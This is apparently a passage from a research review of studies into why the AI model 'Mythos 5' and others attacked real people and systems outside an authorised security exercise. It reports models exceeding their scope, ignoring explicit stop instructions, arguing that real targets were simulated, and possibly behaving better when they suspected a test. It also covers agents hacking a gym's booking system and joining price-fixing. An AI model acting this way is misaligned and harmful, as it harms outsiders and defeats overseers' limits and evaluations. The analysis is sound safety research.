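Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested these two requirements separately. During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a shorter summary so that it still fits in the context. In the summary from just before a decisive step against the developer, the researchers replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the developer's account was older than the exercise, that Mythos 5 had found it through a chance match of keywords, that it was not an authorised target, and that the attack would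 affect real people.

Starting from the edited summary, the researchers either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the developer and the scope of the exercise. When it continued, another model made up the replies to its commands, so nothing reached the internet.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25. These samples are small. Even if the model had an 11% chance of stopping with 16 clarifications, it would continue in all 25 runs about one time in 20. The 3 in 25 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. The explicit instruction clearly helped, but the model still ignored it too often. In ordinary use, such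 an instruction would usually come from the user or the system prompt, where it might carry more weight than in a summary.

All seven models in the main comparison except Claude Opus 5.5 often continued in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that doing so would harm a real person. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be reliable.

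In their reasoning, models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs where they went ahead, depending on the model. In some of these runs, the model gave up one target after considering the harm but later attacked the developer.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers about a situation are a poor guide to what an agent built on that model will do. One of their reasons is that the two receive different inputs. A questionnaire might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would find the same news in a cheerful email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and would have to notice that it mattered. Mythos 5's inconsistency must have another cause, because the model had the same summary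 whether it was answering or continuing.

### Reasons for calling the developer simulated

When Mythos 5 answered that the developer was simulated, it usually gave reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of reason that they judged clearly invalid. The most common, in 90% of responses, was that the developer's project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many real programmers use such assistants. Another, in 17%, was that a responsible exercise would never have a model attack a stranger, so the developer could not be a stranger. That argument assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

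In 12% of responses, the model treated the year 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial and used this to justify an attack. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June 2026, so the model was making the same mistake Gemini had made with correct dates.

None of the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the developer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which a model's conclusions depend partly on whether they would let it continue its task. But this evidence is weaker than it may appear, because the developer was real. A model that reached this conclusion had good reasons available, so invalid reasons were more likely to accompany the wrong conclusion. A model that sincerely started from a strong assumption that everything in an exercise is simulated could also make errors only toward concluding that the developer was not real.

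Two other results are harder to explain in this way. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability is not the cause. It also became more likely to call the developer simulated as its attack went on, even with all 16 clarifications in the summary. A model used as a judge found that what Mythos 5 had learned in the meantime was evidence against a link between the developer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for one in only one run. A persistent assumption doesn't explain this result, because contrary evidence should not make an assumption stronger.

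### A hundred other exercises

One incident might be a fluke, so the same researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to reach a permitted target. The model could keep trying, give up, or target people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to attack an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason found in its reasoning.

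| Model | Runs | Attempted an attack on an outsider | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
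| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly declined because of scope or harm, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be difficult, so a more capable model that reasoned the same way might attack. Opus 4.8's rate is probably too low, because it ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

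In the runs where models went ahead, they reasoned about real-world harm more often than in the repeated incident, with rates ranging from 40% for Mythos 5 to 99% for GPT-6 Astra. One likely cause is that these runs were longer and began before any attack, while the repeated incident began in the middle of one. The models sometimes treated a routine message telling them to continue as permission, or accepted the harm as a side effect.

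GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly concluded, in its reasoning, that the replies to its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol reached that conclusion in 24% of its runs and the other models in fewer than 10%. A model that concludes that no real people are involved may reason about harm to outsiders only as part of the scenario, although GPT-6 Astra was still breaking the rules of the exercise.

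The newer Anthropic models seemed to behave much better than Mythos 5, but their reasoning also mentioned much more often that the exercise might be a test of their conduct. Mythos 5's reasoning raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test. The evaluation cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also relied on Opus 5 to simulate the world and to grade every model's output, including its own.

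### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic published its own study of the incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day in October. It reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum, the company and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, is also reviewing the transcripts but had apparently not published its findings by early December 2026.

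Anthropic's September report provides more detailed evidence from other incidents, which happened in its own evaluations. In one, Anthropic told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open, and the model attacked real systems. Anthropic had at first explained that its models believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have inferred a model's beliefs from what it wrote.

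Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the result of each command from the incident, one at a time and without the preceding text. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three results, or 1%, that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the rest were real or simulated.

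The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged this about 88% of the time. Later, when it carried out the harmful step, it almost never did. The rate of acknowledgement fell after the software first replaced the record with a summary, but rose back to about 40% after the second replacement.

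In another experiment, the researchers edited what the model saw just before it committed to the plan. When the model saw signs of a real system, the share of runs in which its reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting because it believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it act less often.

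The model did behave differently when told bluntly that the system was on the public internet. It never continued by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that Mythos 5 continued despite 16 clarifications. The incidents and wording differed, but where the statements appeared in the context may also matter. Anthropic's statement was in the most recent result the model had read, whereas AISI's clarifications were in a long summary that was further back in the context with every turn.

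A third experiment supports that interpretation. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing in its context was a reminder of which systems were in scope. It stopped 55% of the time when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. XenoSpectrum similarly reports that recognising harm early made attacks less likely, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

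### A small chance of harming someone

A model that thinks its target is probably simulated still has to consider that it may be wrong. In one case, researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called this figure a lazy hedge and reduced it to 1–2% or less. Across cases where it admitted some possibility of harm and was then asked this question, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

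Lowering the estimate does not solve the problem. Let p be the probability that the target is real, h the harm an attack would do to a real target, and b the benefit of going ahead. On a simple comparison of expected harm and benefit, the model should act only if

b > p × h, or equivalently h / b < 1 / p

If there is a 5% chance that the target is real, the expected benefit of attacking outweighs the expected harm only if the harm to a real target would be less than 20 times the benefit. At 1%, the limit is 100 times. The benefit here is progress in a practice exercise, and a break-in at a real company could easily be more than 100 times as bad. Mythos 5 argued about how likely the target was to be real when it should have considered how much harm an attack could do. The comparison also leaves out that nobody had authorised an attack on a real target.

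### Missing, unused or overruled

Several results count against the simplest explanation of all this, which is that Mythos 5 had no representation of real people beyond the exercise. Given a summary with a few clarifications, the model answered that the attack would harm a real person. One clarification mentioned real people and real consequences, but the model can't always have been repeating it. The researchers chose the clarifications at random, and about four were usually enough, so many of the correct answers must have come from summaries without that sentence. The copies that judged 79% of results to be real also had no such sentence to repeat.

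The evidence from inside the network is weaker. Mythos 5's reasoning referred to the environment as simulated in 234 steps. For 44 of those steps, a tool that translates activations into words produced a description of something real. Such tools sometimes invent things, so Anthropic treats this result only as a hint.

A second possibility is that the model can represent people outside the task but does not do so during a long task unless something prompts it, much as CodeLlama worked out the contents of a box only when a question named that box. This fits the many runs in which the reasoning never mentioned harm, and the finding that reminders quickly lost their effect. It does not explain why a model would raise the possibility of harm and then go ahead, or why Mythos 5 acted just as often when its reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real.

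Motivated reasoning explains those cases better. The model puts the task first and argues that the developer isn't real because a real developer would be an obstacle. This explanation doesn't require the model to feel a wish to continue. Training that rewards finished tasks could favour reasoning that concludes the model may proceed, whatever the evidence. An experiment with an unreleased Anthropic model, which had attacked outside systems after losing access to its permitted target, fits this account. When the model was given a way to end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing the target. Later in the task, after it had debated whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns only 40% of the time.

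The last possibility is a habit from simulated training. Models learn to act as agents in artificial environments where the people and companies are usually invented, so they would rarely be penalized for ignoring the interests of outsiders. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training contributed in something like this way, but they had no access to it. Anthropic did, and found no single root cause. It saw examples of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more frequent as training went on. Adding more training environments designed to teach good conduct reduced the bias. A habit of acting as if it didn't matter whether a situation was simulated would explain why Mythos 5 kept acting when its stated belief changed, whereas a habit of *believing* that everything is simulated would not.

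The evidence suggests that Mythos 5 represents people outside the task but often doesn't use that representation and sometimes finds reasons to dismiss it. We still don't know where this tendency came from. The experiments come almost entirely from security exercises, where the model's task is to attack something, and in nearly all of them another model simulated the real world.

### Ordinary requests and later effects

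Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to conduct a cyberattack. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relays media reports of a possible exception. Someone in Australia reportedly asked an AI agent to book an early morning gym class, and the agent hacked into the gym's system and removed another person's reservation to make room, which the user had not intended. If the story is accurate, a stranger lost their place because of a harmless request. But we can't tell from a second-hand anecdote whether the agent considered the stranger at all.

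In a simulated company described in Anthropic's September report, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Price-fixing harms customers, who are outside the task and pay the higher prices later. This is the same inconsistency between judging and acting, without any hacking, and it matches the case in which DeepSeek foresaw the chlorine gas and poured the bleach anyway.

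AISI's repetition of the July incident also involved delayed effects. When models did not continue the attack, they typically left in place what they had already done to the developer. A developer who came across that work a week later could still be harmed by it. A model that represented its actions as persisting in the real world would have a reason to undo or at least report them. However, this is not clear evidence that the models had forgotten the effects, since some may have thought that any further contact would also be out of scope.

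These cases show that a model can recognise a harm and still cause it. The gym member, the customers and the developer were all strangers who could be harmed later, so none of the cases separates harm to a stranger from delayed harm. A test like the candle design could separate them by giving an agent four versions of the same request, such as finding the user a place in a full class. The quickest solution would harm either the user or a stranger, either today or in a month. The table shows what each kind of agent should do.

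| What the agent overlooks | User, today | User, in a month | Stranger, today | Stranger, in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Avoids harm | Avoids harm | Avoids harm | Avoids harm |
| People outside the task | Avoids harm | Avoids harm | Causes harm | Causes harm |
| Effects that arrive later | Avoids harm | Causes harm | Avoids harm | Causes harm |

A fifth version, in which the class has a free place and booking it harms nobody, would identify agents that avoid harm only by doing nothing. Asking about the harm in a separate copy of each conversation would help distinguish agents that cannot foresee that the stranger will lose their place from agents that can but book it anyway.
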